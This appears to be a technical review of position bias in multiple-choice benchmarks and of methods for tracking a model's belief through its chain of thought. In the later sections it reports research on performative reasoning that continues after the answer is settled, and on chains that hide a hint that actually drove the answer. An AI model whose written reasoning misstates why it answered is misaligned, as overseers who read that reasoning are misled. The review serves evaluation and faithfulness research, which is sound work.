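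The number of calls also affects the strict score directly. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 95% of the time, with random errors that have nothing to do with order. It would get all four of four calls right 81% of the time, but all 24 of 24 calls right only 29% of the time. Strict scores are comparable only when they use the same number of orderings, and both random errors and position bias lower them.

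### Changing the test

Other remedies change the prompt. In *SCOPE*, Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025) arranged the options to counter each model's preference for certain positions. They first had the model pick from random letters in thousands of prompts with no meaningful question, and recorded the share of picks pᵢ that went to each position i. For every real question, they then drew the correct answer's position at random, with probabilities proportional to 1/pᵢ. They also tended to put the wrong option closest in meaning to the correct answer far from it, and they replaced the option letters with identical dashes.

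Suppose a model picks the four places 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time. SCOPE would put the correct answer there with probabilities of 12%, 16%, 24% and 48%. A model that ignored the question would then be right

0.40 × 0.12 + 0.30 × 0.16 + 0.20 × 0.24 + 0.10 × 0.48 = 19.2%

of the time. Jeong and colleagues describe this as equalising luck between models, but their proof shows only that luck cannot exceed 1/n with n options. An unbiased model has a 25% chance here, and a biased one has less. Putting the correct answer at every place equally often would give exactly 25% for any set of preferences. SCOPE therefore overcorrects, and it does so more for models with stronger preferences.

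The method also assumes that preferences on meaningless prompts carry over to real questions, and there is some evidence that they do. Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy on MMLU fell from 67.0% to 53.3% when the researchers put the correct answers only in positions it tended to avoid. Moving the similar wrong option away from the correct one changed its accuracy by less than a percentage point, so that step seems to matter less.

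Nowak and colleagues built a protocol from their combination of dashes and written-out options that needs neither the answer key nor a calibration stage. A small embedding model, which represents the meaning of sentences as vectors, finds the option most similar to the language model's answer. The protocol takes one call per question and about 3% more computation.

Across 13 models and five benchmarks, the variance of accuracy between orderings fell to about a third of its value under the standard protocol. It fell to 11% of that value on CommonsenseQA but only to 99% on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options. Part of the improvement came from the experiment's design, because the solved examples gave models a letter to copy on every benchmark except GPQA, as they did in the NonsenseQA tests. On GPQA, the variance fell to 49%.

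Replacing the option letters with dashes doesn't remove any preference a model has for certain positions, which can be a larger problem than a preference for certain letters. Wei and colleagues found that PaLM 2, Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5 were more sensitive to the order of the options than to their letters in 17 of 18 comparisons.

The numbers below are model calls per question. SCOPE also requires running its thousands of calibration prompts once for each model, and its researchers repeated every question five times to check consistency.

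| Remedy | Four options | Ten options | Needs letter probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide out the letter prior | 1.15 | 1.45 | Yes |
| Multiply with the reverse ordering | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Majority vote, ten random orderings | 10 | 10 | No |
| Right under every rotation | 4 | 10 | No |
| Right under every ordering | 24 | 3,628,800 | No |
| SCOPE | 1 | 1 | No |
| Dashes and full-text answers | 1 | 1 | No |

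A model that reasons before answering writes a new chain of thought for each call. A ten-way vote with DeepSeek V4 on GPQA Diamond would take about 330,000 tokens per question.

### Comparing the remedies

Remedies that look equally good on one measure can have very different effects. Ok and colleagues compared two remedies, dividing out the prior and the reversal product, using the same models and questions on benchmarks with four or ten options. They measured how much a model's accuracy varied as all the correct answers were moved from one letter to another, and counted how many pairs of models swapped order in a benchmark's ranking when the options were rotated.

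| | No remedy | Prior | Reversal product | Prior, then product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy range across letters, points | 16.7 | 9.6 | 8.2 | 5.3 |
| Model pairs that change places | 15.4% | 15.4% | 10.6% | 10.6% |
| Questions that stop flipping | – | 3.5% | 15.9% | 16.7% |
| Questions that start flipping | – | 2.7% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| Change in accuracy, points | – | +0.5 | +2.8 | +2.9 |
| Change in share always wrong, points | – | +0.3 | +6.2 | +6.6 |

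Both remedies roughly halved the range across letters. But dividing out the prior barely changed the flip rate, because nearly as many questions started flipping as stopped. The product removed about a third of the flips. It also reduced the number of pairs of models that changed places. Two models can change places only when the order changes whether some answers are right.

Models settled on a wrong answer for about two in five of the questions that the product stabilised, which explains the 6.2-point rise in questions that models always got wrong. On two in five of those questions, models had already been wrong under every rotation, moving between wrong options. In nine cases out of ten, the wrong answer a model settled on was already its most frequent choice. Accuracy rose overall, but by much less than the fall in flips might suggest.

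Using other methods, Hanna and Feng similarly found that making answers less sensitive to order did not reliably make them more accurate. No method was best on all three of cost, accuracy and stability.

Agreement between runs can also be misleading. Nowak and colleagues describe a model that gets every question right in ten runs and every question wrong in an eleventh. Its answers agree in 82% of the pairs of runs. A model that is right 90% of the time in every run has the same agreement rate if it always makes the same mistake on a given question. Reporting the accuracy of each run shows the difference.

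### What to report with a score

A score report should list the orderings used and state whether they form a balanced set, because a flip rate means little without that information. When Ok and colleagues compared different balanced sets of four orderings, about one in ten questions that were stable under the rotations flipped under another set. For most benchmarks, the rotations are a sensible default because they balance the letters and predict the full flip rate well.

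The report should then give the mean accuracy over those orderings, the flip rate and a confidence interval. It should say whether the interval reflects the choice of questions, the choice of orderings or both. Ok and colleagues also recommend reporting the positional skew. If the researcher has applied a remedy, especially a majority vote, the report should also give the flip rate before the remedy.

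Answers can differ often between runs of the same ordering even when accuracy is steady, so the report should also say how often they differ. When Nalbandyan and colleagues ran Llama-3.1 8B on MMLU-Pro five times with one ordering at temperature 0.7, its accuracy varied by only 2.3 points, but two runs gave the same answer just 54% of the time.

An invented report for a four-option benchmark might read: "We ran 1,000 questions under all four rotations, with one call each. Mean accuracy was 71.5%, with a 95% interval of 68.9% to 74.1% that reflects the choice of questions. Accuracy ranged from 70% to 73% across rotations, and the flip rate was 18%. Two calls gave different answers on 3% of questions when the ordering was the same and on 11% when it was different."

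## Reading a model's belief partway through its reasoning

A benchmark score uses only the answer at the end of a chain of thought. To learn whether the reasoning produced that answer, researchers need to know which option the model favoured earlier in the chain. They record a belief trajectory, which is the probability the model gives to each option at successive points. To estimate the probabilities at a given point, they can stop the model and make it answer, have it finish the chain many times from that point, or train a small classifier to predict the answer from the model's internal state. These methods measure different things, so their results often disagree.

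### Stopping the model

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested how much a model's answer depended on its chain of thought. A 175-billion-parameter model wrote roughly four sentences of reasoning for each question in eight multiple-choice tests. The researchers cut each chain after every sentence, asked for the most likely answer and compared it with the answer after the whole chain. Reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions.

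That comparison shows only whether the top answer changed. Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, recorded a probability for every option:

1. The model reads the question x and writes a full chain of thought.
2. The researchers keep the first d% of the chain's tokens, r_d, for d = 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100.
3. They add text that ends the reasoning and begins the answer, then record the probability of each option letter as the next token.

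The result at each depth is

p_d(y) = P(y | x, r_d)

where y is an option. At d = 0 the model answers with no reasoning, and at d = 100 it has the whole chain. The recorded probabilities belong to letters, so a researcher who uses several orderings has to reassign them to contents at every depth.

Lanham's team cut reasoning chains after sentences, and *STEP* cuts them at line breaks. Ballon and colleagues cut by token count, so their cuts can fall in the middle of a calculation.

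The text added to force an answer varies too. For the Qwen3 models, Ballon and colleagues added a sentence saying that time was short, then the marker that ends the model's thinking. Adding the marker alone gave much the same average curves. Individual answers may depend more on the wording. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) describes a test that used two wordings to force answers from the same unfinished chains at 46,360 points. Accuracy differed by only 0.9 percentage points between the two, but early in the chain the wording affected which answer the model gave. A model with a settled but mistaken belief should have given the same wrong answer both times.

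Forced answers also fluctuate during reasoning. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, the top answer of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, switched an average of 3.59 times per chain on multiple-choice questions. Counting only new answers that lasted for several sentences reduced the average to 0.61. Most switches were therefore brief, so a single switch is poor evidence that the model's belief changed.

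### Letting the model finish

A forced answer shows what the model can infer from the text so far. It doesn't show where the reasoning was heading. To find that out, researchers can keep the same unfinished chain, let the model complete it many times and count the answers. Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, define the probability that this estimates as

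q_d(y) = Σ_c P(c | x, r_d) × P(y | x, r_d, c)

where c runs over every way the model might finish the chain.

The table shows both measures for an invented chain about how many numbers there are from 25 to 100.

| Latest sentence | Forced: 76 | Forced: 75 | Forced: 22 or 23 | Completed chains ending in 76 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 8 of 10 |
| "100 minus 25 is 75." | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 7 of 10 |
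| "But both ends count, so add 1." | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 10 of 10 |
| "That makes 76." | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 10 of 10 |

If the model is forced to answer after the first sentence, it answers 75, because that is the only result in the text. It would usually have corrected this if allowed to continue. Someone who looked only at the forced answers would think the model believed the answer was 75.

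Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues also propose ways to summarise a trajectory. They measure the distance between two points as half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. If we treat 22 and 23 as one option, the steps between the forced answers in the table are 0.30, 0.60 and 0.22, which total 1.12. The distance directly from the first row to the last is 0.62. Dividing 0.62 by 1.12 gives a directness of 0.55, where 1 would mean no backtracking.

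They argue against summarising a trajectory by its entropy, a common measure of how evenly the probability is spread. If a model first assigns probability 0.8 to the answer 75 and 0.2 to the answer 76, then swaps the two probabilities, its entropy stays the same even though its leading answer has changed.

With the completed-chain measure, the average probability of the correct answer stays level from the beginning of the chain to the end, as long as the researcher samples everything at one temperature. This rule does not hold for forced answers. Suppose a model ends at 76 in 60% of its chains. Half of its possible first sentences raise that share to 90% and the other half lower it to 30%. The average is still 60%, because these are the same chains grouped by their first sentence. The average can rise only if the researcher selects chains by how they turned out, for instance by plotting the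 probability of whichever answer each chain eventually reached.

Forced answers can improve on average, and that improvement shows how much the written text helps. But with this method too, a plot of the eventual answer's probability is biased towards a rise, because researchers choose which answer to plot after seeing the end of the chain.

The two methods can give very different results. Ballon and colleagues took unfinished reasoning chains that had led GPT-OSS-20B to wrong answers on MMLU-Pro and gave them to the larger GPT-OSS-120B. The larger model was right 17.7% of the time when forced to answer immediately and 61.1% of the time when allowed to continue reasoning first. These were another model's chains, so the gap may be smaller when a model continues its own.

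Agreement is closer on some tasks. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports that on 67% of forecasting questions, a model's forced answer with no reasoning matched its most common answer after reasoning. Forcing the answer cost 50 to 70 times less. The main drawback of completing chains is that each cut point requires many new completions. Ten completions also give only a rough estimate. If the true share of completions with a given answer is 50%, a sample of ten will contain fewer than three or more than seven of them about one time in nine.

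### Looking inside the model

Both of these methods make the model write something new. A probe instead uses the activations, the numbers that a model computes for each token at each of its layers. A linear probe gives option y the score

s_y = w_y · h + b_y

where h is the list of activations for one token, and w_y and b_y are weights that the researcher fits on chains whose final answers are known. A standard formula then turns the scores into probabilities.

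Probing doesn't interrupt the chain, so it comes closest to measuring the model's belief as it writes. But the result depends on the probe as well as the model. A probe can miss information stored in a form it can't decode, or detect information the model doesn't use. The training labels are also questionable because they come from the model's final answer. If a model favoured 75 for half a chain and then switched to 76, the researcher has labelled all its early activations "76".

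### Three measurements on the same models

In the LessWrong post on simple arithmetic questions, Baram Sosis used all three methods on five Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. None of the models had special training in reasoning. Each question had three options, and reasoning raised accuracy in every model.

Sosis had each model write one chain at temperature 0, then cut it after every sentence. Each model completed its chain ten times from each cut at temperature 0.7. Sosis also forced an answer at each cut by adding "The answer is", and trained linear probes on middle-layer activations.

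The smallest model behaved differently throughout. In the other models, when the original chain was right, nearly all the new chains were right too, even those that started from the first sentence. When the original chain was wrong, many new chains from early cuts still reached the right answer, but those from later cuts usually didn't, presumably because the mistake was already in the text.

By contrast, forced answers were still barely more accurate 60% to 80% of the way through the chain than at the start, and they improved sharply only at the end. The linear probes did little better than chance until the model wrote down the result of the calculation. The probes' confidence peaked at that point and again at the words "The answer is". Sosis describes this as reading the answer while the model writes it rather than predicting it.

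The consistency of the completed chains doesn't mean the models knew their answers in advance. A person who multiplies reliably gets the same product every time without knowing it beforehand. Sosis treats completed chains and forced answers as rough upper limits on how much a model could know about its eventual answer, and linear probes as a lower limit. On these questions, the limits are far apart for most of the chain.

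Letter preferences made the results harder to interpret. Without reasoning, the smallest model chose C on 74% of the questions, B on the rest and A on none. With reasoning, it chose A on 6%, B on 39% and C on 55%. The two largest models had almost no letter preference when they reasoned first.

Letter preferences in the forced answers could change from one sentence to the next, and they produced a convincing but false result. Sosis trained new probes to predict the forced answer at each point, because the final answer was a doubtful target for early activations. The new probes had lower error. Their estimates also split into two groups early in the chain and came together abruptly partway through, as if the models had held one of two beliefs and then resolved the question.

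The split came from the first sentence. If forced answers lean towards C after the first sentence and towards B after the second, a probe can predict the letter fairly well by detecting which sentence it is in, without any information about the problem. When Sosis trained the probes on a subset of the data without the letter imbalance, most of the pattern disappeared. Averaging over orderings would remove the same imbalance from the forced answers.

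### Whether the content of the chain matters

Sosis's models were small and dated from before reasoning training became common. Ballon and colleagues tested five models that had it, on GPQA Diamond and all of MMLU-Pro, with three runs of each. On GPQA Diamond, accuracy ranged from 31% to 42% with no reasoning and from 49% to 73% with the full chain. It rose fastest over the last 40% of the chain.

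A longer prompt, or one that looks like reasoning, might raise accuracy by itself. To test this, the researchers replaced each chain with text of the same length: random tokens, the beginning of a chain about another question, or the original tokens in random order. The table shows the results for MMLU-Pro. Its last three columns give the percentage-point change from no reasoning.

| Model | No reasoning | Full chain | Random tokens | Another question's chain | Shuffled tokens |
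|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 40.4% | 69.7% | −0.3 | −6.2 | +6.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.1% | 61.1% | +0.7 | −7.2 | +4.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 50.4% | 76.6% | −0.8 | −14.1 | +6.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 42.5% | 74.6% | −1.0 | −18.4 | +10.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 46.4% | 79.4% | −1.6 | −13.3 | +10.8 |

The models must be using the chain's content about the question. Length doesn't explain the gains, because random tokens made almost no difference. The style of reasoning doesn't explain them either, because reasoning about another question lowered accuracy.

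Shuffling the tokens preserved between a quarter and a third of the gain, possibly because a finished chain usually contains its answer, which survives the shuffling. This suggests that some of the late rise in accuracy comes from the model reading a conclusion already in the text, as in Sosis's arithmetic problems.

On GPQA Diamond, the models' answers to between 7% and 11% of questions changed from right to wrong over the chain of reasoning. The models also became more confident in their wrong answers, and ended almost as confident in them as in their right ones. A trajectory that climbs to 0.99 therefore shows that the model has settled on an answer, but is weak evidence that the answer is correct.

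These controls show that the content of the reasoning changes the probabilities. Because none of them reorders the options, they don't show how much of any one probability comes from the option's letter or position.

### A letter preference caused by formatting

Qwen3-8B scored lower on both benchmarks than the smaller Qwen3-4B, and its accuracy fell over the last tenth of the chain. Ballon and colleagues traced this to `\boxed{}`, a formatting command that puts a box around a final result in mathematical writing. The command appeared in 27% of Qwen3-8B's chains. On MMLU-Pro, those chains led to very different readouts:

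| Qwen3-8B on MMLU-Pro | Chains with `\boxed{}` | Other chains |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is A | 68.3% | 11.4% |
| Accuracy | 33.6% | 71.6% |

The method records the probabilities of bare letters as the next token, but a model that has been writing boxed answers may begin its answer with the formatting command instead. The probabilities fit this explanation. At the end of the chain, Qwen3-8B gave tokens other than the option letters an average probability of 25.5%, compared with 5.1% for Qwen3-4B and 1.9% for Qwen3-14B. If the boxed chains account for most of that, only a small probability was left for the option letters in those chains, and most of it happened to go to A.

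Researchers usually divide each letter's probability by the total for all the letters, which hides how much probability went to other tokens. If A has a probability of 0.03 and the other letters total 0.01, A's confidence becomes 0.75. Reports of belief trajectories should therefore include the total probability of other tokens at each depth.

If the boxed chains had been as accurate as the rest, Qwen3-8B would have scored about 72%, between the smaller and larger Qwen3 models. That estimate may be too high, since the model might use boxes more often on questions it finds hard. Still, this case shows that a letter preference can appear late in a chain, in a model that showed little sign of it earlier, so testing for position bias only before the model reasons would miss it.

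### Early answers and late answers

Researchers disagree about how early a model's final answer becomes readable. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that it is often readable from the start. They tested GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, on questions from GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of part of MMLU. Their attention probe averaged over all the tokens so far, with learned weights, instead of using only one token.

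On MMLU-Redux, both the probe and forced answers predicted the model's final answer well from the first steps. On GPQA Diamond, both were much less accurate at first and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues also had another language model read the unfinished chain and identify which answer, if any, the reasoning was leaning towards. On MMLU-Redux, this monitor took much longer to identify the answer than the probe or forced answers did. They call such reasoning performative, because the model keeps writing as if it were undecided after its final answer can be predicted.

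A linear-probe study of Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, seems to contradict this. The reasoning chains averaged 260 tokens, and the probes' accuracy stayed near chance until about 40 tokens before the end. It reached the model's own accuracy only in the last ten tokens.

The two experiments differed in nearly every respect:

| | Boppana and colleagues | Gemma-3-27B study |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | MMLU-Redux and GPQA Diamond, four options | 500 from MMLU-Pro, cut to two options |
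| Probe input | All tokens so far | One token |
| Probe target | The model's final answer | The correct answer |
| Part of the chain | All of it | The last 100 tokens |

The type of probe probably matters most. On DeepSeek-R1's MMLU-Redux chains, Boppana and colleagues' linear probe was right only 31.9% of the time, averaged over the whole chain, while their attention probe was right 88.0% of the time. With only the linear probe, they too would have concluded that the answer wasn't readable until late. An attention probe trained on random labels reached only 28.2%, so the attention probe was not computing the answers by itself. Always guessing the most common letter would have scored about 28%, so a strong overall preference for one letter can't explain the 88% either.

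The Gemma study also had little data for fitting its probes, with about 5,000 activations per token and only 500 independent questions. The probes had to predict the correct answer, which the model itself missed 14% of the time. Because the study covered only the last 100 tokens, it can't show whether the answer was readable near the beginning of a typical chain.

Linear probes sometimes find an answer early. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that these probes could predict the final answer from activations just before the chain began. Shifting the activations in the direction the probe had found also changed the model's answer, which is evidence that the model uses this information. Fitting a probe to one fixed point is easier than fitting one that works anywhere in a long chain.

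Difficulty explains much of the rest. A large model can answer many MMLU questions from memory, so a forced answer with no reasoning is often right. On harder questions, the model has to work out the answer in its chain of thought. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Qwen3-4B's forced answer never changed on 59% of multiple-choice questions but only 19% of mathematics problems with numerical answers. Part of that difference is luck, since an early guess is much more likely to match the final answer when there are only four options than when the answer can be any number.

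*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) excludes examples the model already got right without reasoning, and keeps only those where the chain of thought raised the probability of the correct answer by at least 0.5. This is sensible for finding the step at which an answer forms, but it can't show how often the model had the answer from the start.

### What an early or late signal means

A model's answer may be readable before the model has decided on it. Boppana and colleagues told their monitor not to solve the question itself and to give no answer when the text showed no clear leaning. On an easy question, the monitor therefore couldn't answer until the model wrote something decisive, while a forced answer could draw on what the model remembered. The gap between the two shows that the model could have answered sooner, but not that it had stopped considering the alternatives.

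Some of their evidence suggests that the reasoning was not all for show. In 215 of 522 MMLU-Redux chains, the probe's confidence in DeepSeek-R1's final answer was at least 90% throughout. Those chains had less than half as many corrections, sudden realisations and other changes of course per step as the others. In one of the others, on a Python question, the probe's top answer was at first one that was right for an older version of the language. It changed at about the point where the difference between versions came up in the chain.

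A late signal is also ambiguous, because a probe may detect the next word instead of the final answer. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested this in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, using puzzles in which Qwen3.5-4B names several candidates before choosing one. At the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate, one probe predicted which candidate the model would name next with 96.6% accuracy. Another predicted the final answer with only 22.1% accuracy, close to chance.

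The final answer became readable just before the model wrote it. The probe was right 18% of the time sixteen tokens before the answer, 39% at four tokens before and 86% at one token before. The late rise in the Gemma study looks much the same, so those probes may have been picking up the answer as the model prepared to write it.

Yet Han and colleagues found the opposite with Qwen3-8B on MMLU. Using an attention probe over the whole chain so far, they could predict the final answer much more easily than the next option letter, even before the chain had mentioned any letter. The model, task, probe and cut points all differed from the earlier experiment, and an attempt to vary them separately failed because some probes didn't train properly. Their result is a reason to test any answer probe against the next option the model will mention, but it doesn't overturn the evidence that easy answers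 can be read early.

The same caution applies at the end of a chain. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that can act or abstain, found that probes predicted the decision no better than a text-only baseline three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, but almost perfectly at the end. The activations at that point may simply contain a copy of the reason the model has just written.

### Flat and rising trajectories

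The shape of a trajectory also depends on the model's training. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* compares three kinds of model on tests of common sense, logic and science. After reasoning, models trained to follow instructions changed their initial answer in 25% of cases, and models trained by reinforcement learning to reason did so in 24%. Distilled models, which learn by imitating the chains of a stronger reasoning model, changed theirs in 65%.

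The distilled models' confidence in their final answer often jumped near the end of the chain, frequently at the last step. The instruction-trained models mostly had flat trajectories, except on hard questions such as those in GPQA. A model can seriously consider the alternatives and return to its first answer, which leaves its top answer unchanged. The difference in trajectories therefore doesn't establish that the distilled models were deliberating and the others were justifying answers they had already chosen.

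The researchers tested the link between a reasoning chain's influence and its honesty by adding hints to the prompt, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured one option. They then examined the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. If the hint alone had determined the answer, the model's confidence in the suggested option should have been high before the reasoning began.

In some distilled models, confidence in the suggested option rose over the chain of thought, although the chain never mentioned the hint as a reason. In the models trained by reinforcement learning, confidence was high from the start and stayed nearly level, even when the chain gave the hint as the reason for the answer. The shape of the trajectory therefore doesn't show by itself whether the explanation includes the real cause of the answer.

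## Permuting the options along a belief trajectory

If every readout uses the same option order, a rise in confidence could reflect either an option's content or its letter. This ambiguity matters for the work of Sondej, Kašpárek and colleagues (2025). In *How LLM Beliefs Change During Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, they tried to track a model's beliefs while it solved a logical problem. They argue that changes in these beliefs could reveal which parts of a chain causally influence the answer and which are "fake reasoning manufactured to sound plausible". *Exploring belief states in LLM chains of thought* classifies their approach as active intervention, unlike probes, which only read a model's activations.

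A sentence in the reasoning can influence the answer by shifting the model's letter preference, without adding to the argument. Some sentences did this in Sosis's small models. Repeating the readouts with the answer options assigned to different letters helps to distinguish such sentences from real steps in the reasoning.

### The procedure

1. Choose M orderings of the K options. For each one, record which letter stands beside each content.
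2. Put the question to the model in each ordering.
3. Have the model write a chain of thought for each ordering, or reuse one chain for all of them.
4. Cut every chain at the same depths, such as 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%.
5. At each cut, end the reasoning and record the probability of every option letter, as well as the total for all other tokens.
6. Assign each letter's probability to the content beside it in that ordering.
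7. At each depth, average each content's probabilities over the orderings.

Zheng and colleagues give a formula for the average when the model answers directly. With the depth d added, it becomes

p̄_d(j) = (1/M) × Σ_π P(a_π(j) | x_π, r_π,d)

where a_π(j) is the letter beside content j in ordering π, x_π is the prompt and r_π,d is the first d% of the chain used with that ordering.

Step 5 has some practical problems. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tracked the beliefs of seven open models as evidence arrived over a conversation, using a two-option readout in their simplest task. They counted "A" and "a", with or without a leading space, as the same answer. If the two letters' combined probability was below 0.01, they recorded a probability of 0.5 and flagged it. In a trajectory it would be safer to leave a gap, because a recorded 0.5 looks like a sudden loss of confidence.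 Boppana and colleagues made stray tokens less likely in DeepSeek-R1 by ending its reasoning and opening a data field named "answer", so that a letter was the natural next token.

Step 6 can go wrong without any visible sign. *A novel method for analyzing output variations from large language model* (2026), a dataset of letter scores under different orderings, names each ordering with a string of digits. In 1230, the first digit means the first content moves to place 1, counting from 0. The list therefore shows the fourth content at the top, followed by the first, second and third. Someone could easily misread 1230 as a list that starts with the second content.

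The second ordering from the earlier example, which listed 23, 75, 76 and 22 with probabilities of 0.10, 0.45, 0.40 and 0.05, is named 1230 under this convention. Reading that name the wrong way assigns 0.45 to 22 and only 0.10 to 76. A test that rotates three or more options will catch this mistake, but one that swaps two options or reverses the list won't, because both readings then give the same result.

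### Which orderings to use

Each extra ordering adds one readout at every depth. With eleven depths and four options, the four rotations take 44 readouts per question and all 24 orderings take 264. With ten options, the rotations take 110 readouts and all the orderings take nearly 40 million.

| Orderings | Readouts per cut, 4 options | Readouts per cut, 10 options | What cancels | What can remain |
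|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordering and its reverse | 2 | 2 | Preferences that are opposite at mirrored places | A preference for the ends over the middle |
| Rotations | 4 | 10 | Any fixed preference for a letter or place | Effects of neighbouring options |
| Random sample of M | M | M | Nothing exactly | Chance imbalance, which shrinks as M grows |
| All orderings | 24 | 3,628,800 | Every effect of the starting order | Nothing that depends on the starting order |

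The cancellations in the first two rows are exact only if the researcher averages on the right scale. The small random sample is the least balanced choice, because four independent random orderings put a given option's content in each of the four positions exactly once only about 9% of the time. A larger random sample also varies which options are next to each other, and the spread of its results can be used to calculate a confidence interval.

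Rotating the options puts each one in every position once, but mostly keeps the same options next to each other. In the four rotations of 75, 76, 22 and 23, the option 76 comes directly after 75 in three and comes first in the other. It never comes directly after 22 or 23. If placing 75 just before 76 makes their difference of one affect the model's answer, averaging over the rotations does not remove that effect.

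In *Consider, Then Choose*, Huang, Teng and colleagues (2026) tested how much such arrangements matter. The models answered immediately, as a model does at a readout. The researchers averaged each model's log probabilities over the rotations of one starting order, then over the rotations of a shuffled starting order. If the models' only biases were fixed preferences for letters and positions, the two averages would agree.

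With four options, the top answer differed on 2.5% of classification questions, averaged over two models and two datasets. With 20 options, it differed on 8.0%. On MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options, it differed on 24.7% of questions for Qwen3-8B and 16.2% for Gemma 4 12B. Without averaging, the figures were 44.4% and 31.9%. The top answer also differed on 0.3% of two-option questions. Two rotations cover every possible ordering of two options, so those differences must have another cause, such as rounding.

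A further experiment used questions with 20 options. Huang and colleagues first had the model judge each option on its own, which gave a ranking that the order could not affect. They then shuffled only some of the options:

| Options shuffled | Answers changed, Qwen3-8B | Answers changed, Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the top three | 14.0% | 7.2% |
| Only the other 17 | 15.3% | 6.0% |
| All 20 | 17.8% | 11.0% |

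In the second row, the three leading options kept their letters and places, so a preference for those letters or places can't explain the changes. Rearranging options that the model had practically ruled out was enough to change its answer. The effect may well be smaller in a list of four options, where there are fewer to rearrange.

A different set of four orderings balances the immediate neighbours as well as the places:

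| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering 1 | 75 | 76 | 23 | 22 |
| Ordering 2 | 76 | 22 | 75 | 23 |
| Ordering 3 | 22 | 23 | 76 | 75 |
| Ordering 4 | 23 | 75 | 22 | 76 |

In a Williams design, each content appears once at every letter and directly follows every other content once. For any even number of options K, such a design exists with K orderings. It needs no more orderings than the rotations, but it balances only immediate neighbours, not the whole arrangement.

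The choice among balanced sets of orderings seems to matter little for averages over many four-option questions. Zheng and colleagues found that other sets corrected position bias about as well as rotations did. But rotations can miss the effect of order on individual questions. In tests by Ok and colleagues, they revealed only 77% of the questions that a model got right under some of the 24 orderings and wrong under others. A researcher interpreting the trajectory of a single question should therefore use all 24 if possible. For a benchmark average, starting the rotations from a different random order for each question helps keep any particular arrangement of neighbours from dominating.

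Huang and colleagues also propose a method, Runoff, whose orderings don't depend on the original list. The model first judges each option alone with a yes-or-no question, and Runoff ranks the options by the results. It keeps the top options that together hold 99% of the probability, with a minimum of three. The model then compares only those, in rotations of their ranked order. Shuffling the original list changed none of the two models' answers. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro was lower than when averaging over all rotations, by 1.5 points for Qwen3-8B and 3.1 for Gemma 4 12B.

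Runoff would need to use the same set of options for the whole chain if it were applied to a belief trajectory. Otherwise, the set of leading options could differ from one cut to the next, and a content's probability might jump only because that content had entered or left the comparison.

### Averaging probabilities or log-odds

Consider the question about the list from 25 to 100 with only two options, 76 and 75. At some point in the chain, the model's log-odds for 76 are 1, which means that it believes in 76 about 2.7 times as strongly as in 75. It also has a preference for whatever stands at A, worth 2 on the same scale. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns log-odds of x into a probability:

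- With 76 at A, the log-odds are 1 + 2 = 3, and the probability of 76 is 0.953.
- With 76 at B, the log-odds are 1 − 2 = −1, and the probability of 76 is 0.269.

The mean of the two probabilities is 0.611. The mean of the log-odds is 1, which corresponds to a probability of 0.731, the belief the example started with.

It does so because the example assumes that content and place each add a fixed amount to the log-odds, whatever the ordering. Taking the logarithm of PriDe's product of belief and prior gives the same kind of sum. With more than two options, the researcher averages each content's log probabilities, exponentiates the averages and divides each result by the sum of the results. Under the same assumption, any balanced set of orderings removes the preference exactly.

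Samanta and colleagues instead assume that each position adds a fixed offset to the probability itself. The offsets must sum to zero because the probabilities always total 1, so averaging the probabilities over the rotations cancels them. The two readouts in the example fit this account equally well, with a belief of 0.611 and an offset of 0.342 in favour of A. Each assumption has two unknowns, so we can't tell from two readouts which one is right.

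A whole trajectory can show whether the preference is a fixed offset in probability or in log-odds. If the belief rose to 0.9 and the probability offset stayed the same, the model would have to give 76 a probability of 1.242 at A, which is impossible. A fixed preference in log-odds always keeps the probability below 1. The next table shows such a preference, again worth 2, as the log-odds for 76 rise from 0 to 1, 2 and 4 over an invented chain.

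| Depth | 76 at A | 76 at B | Mean probability | From mean log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 30% | 0.953 | 0.269 | 0.611 | 0.731 |
| 60% | 0.982 | 0.500 | 0.741 | 0.881 |
| 100% | 0.998 | 0.881 | 0.939 | 0.982 |

The model's belief is the same in both orderings, and it starts out evenly split. But a researcher who saw only the first ordering would conclude that the model had settled on 76 before it began to reason, while one who saw only the second would conclude that reasoning had reversed its answer.

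The gap between the two orderings also shrinks, from 0.76 to 0.12, although the preference for A never changes. As the model's belief in the content gets stronger, the same preference shifts the probability less. The researcher has to compare log-odds to find out whether the preference weakened. Here, the gap in log-odds is 4 at every depth.

With two options and this kind of preference, averaging probabilities always pulls the result towards 0.5. This affects how to read Samanta and colleagues' experiment, in which models saw a series of coin flips and predicted the next one. Compared with a correct statistical calculation, smaller models' predictions often stayed too close to 0.5, while larger models often became too confident. If the smaller models had strong letter preferences, averaging may partly explain why their predictions stayed too close to 0.5. It can't explain the larger models'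 overconfidence, because averaging would have reduced it.

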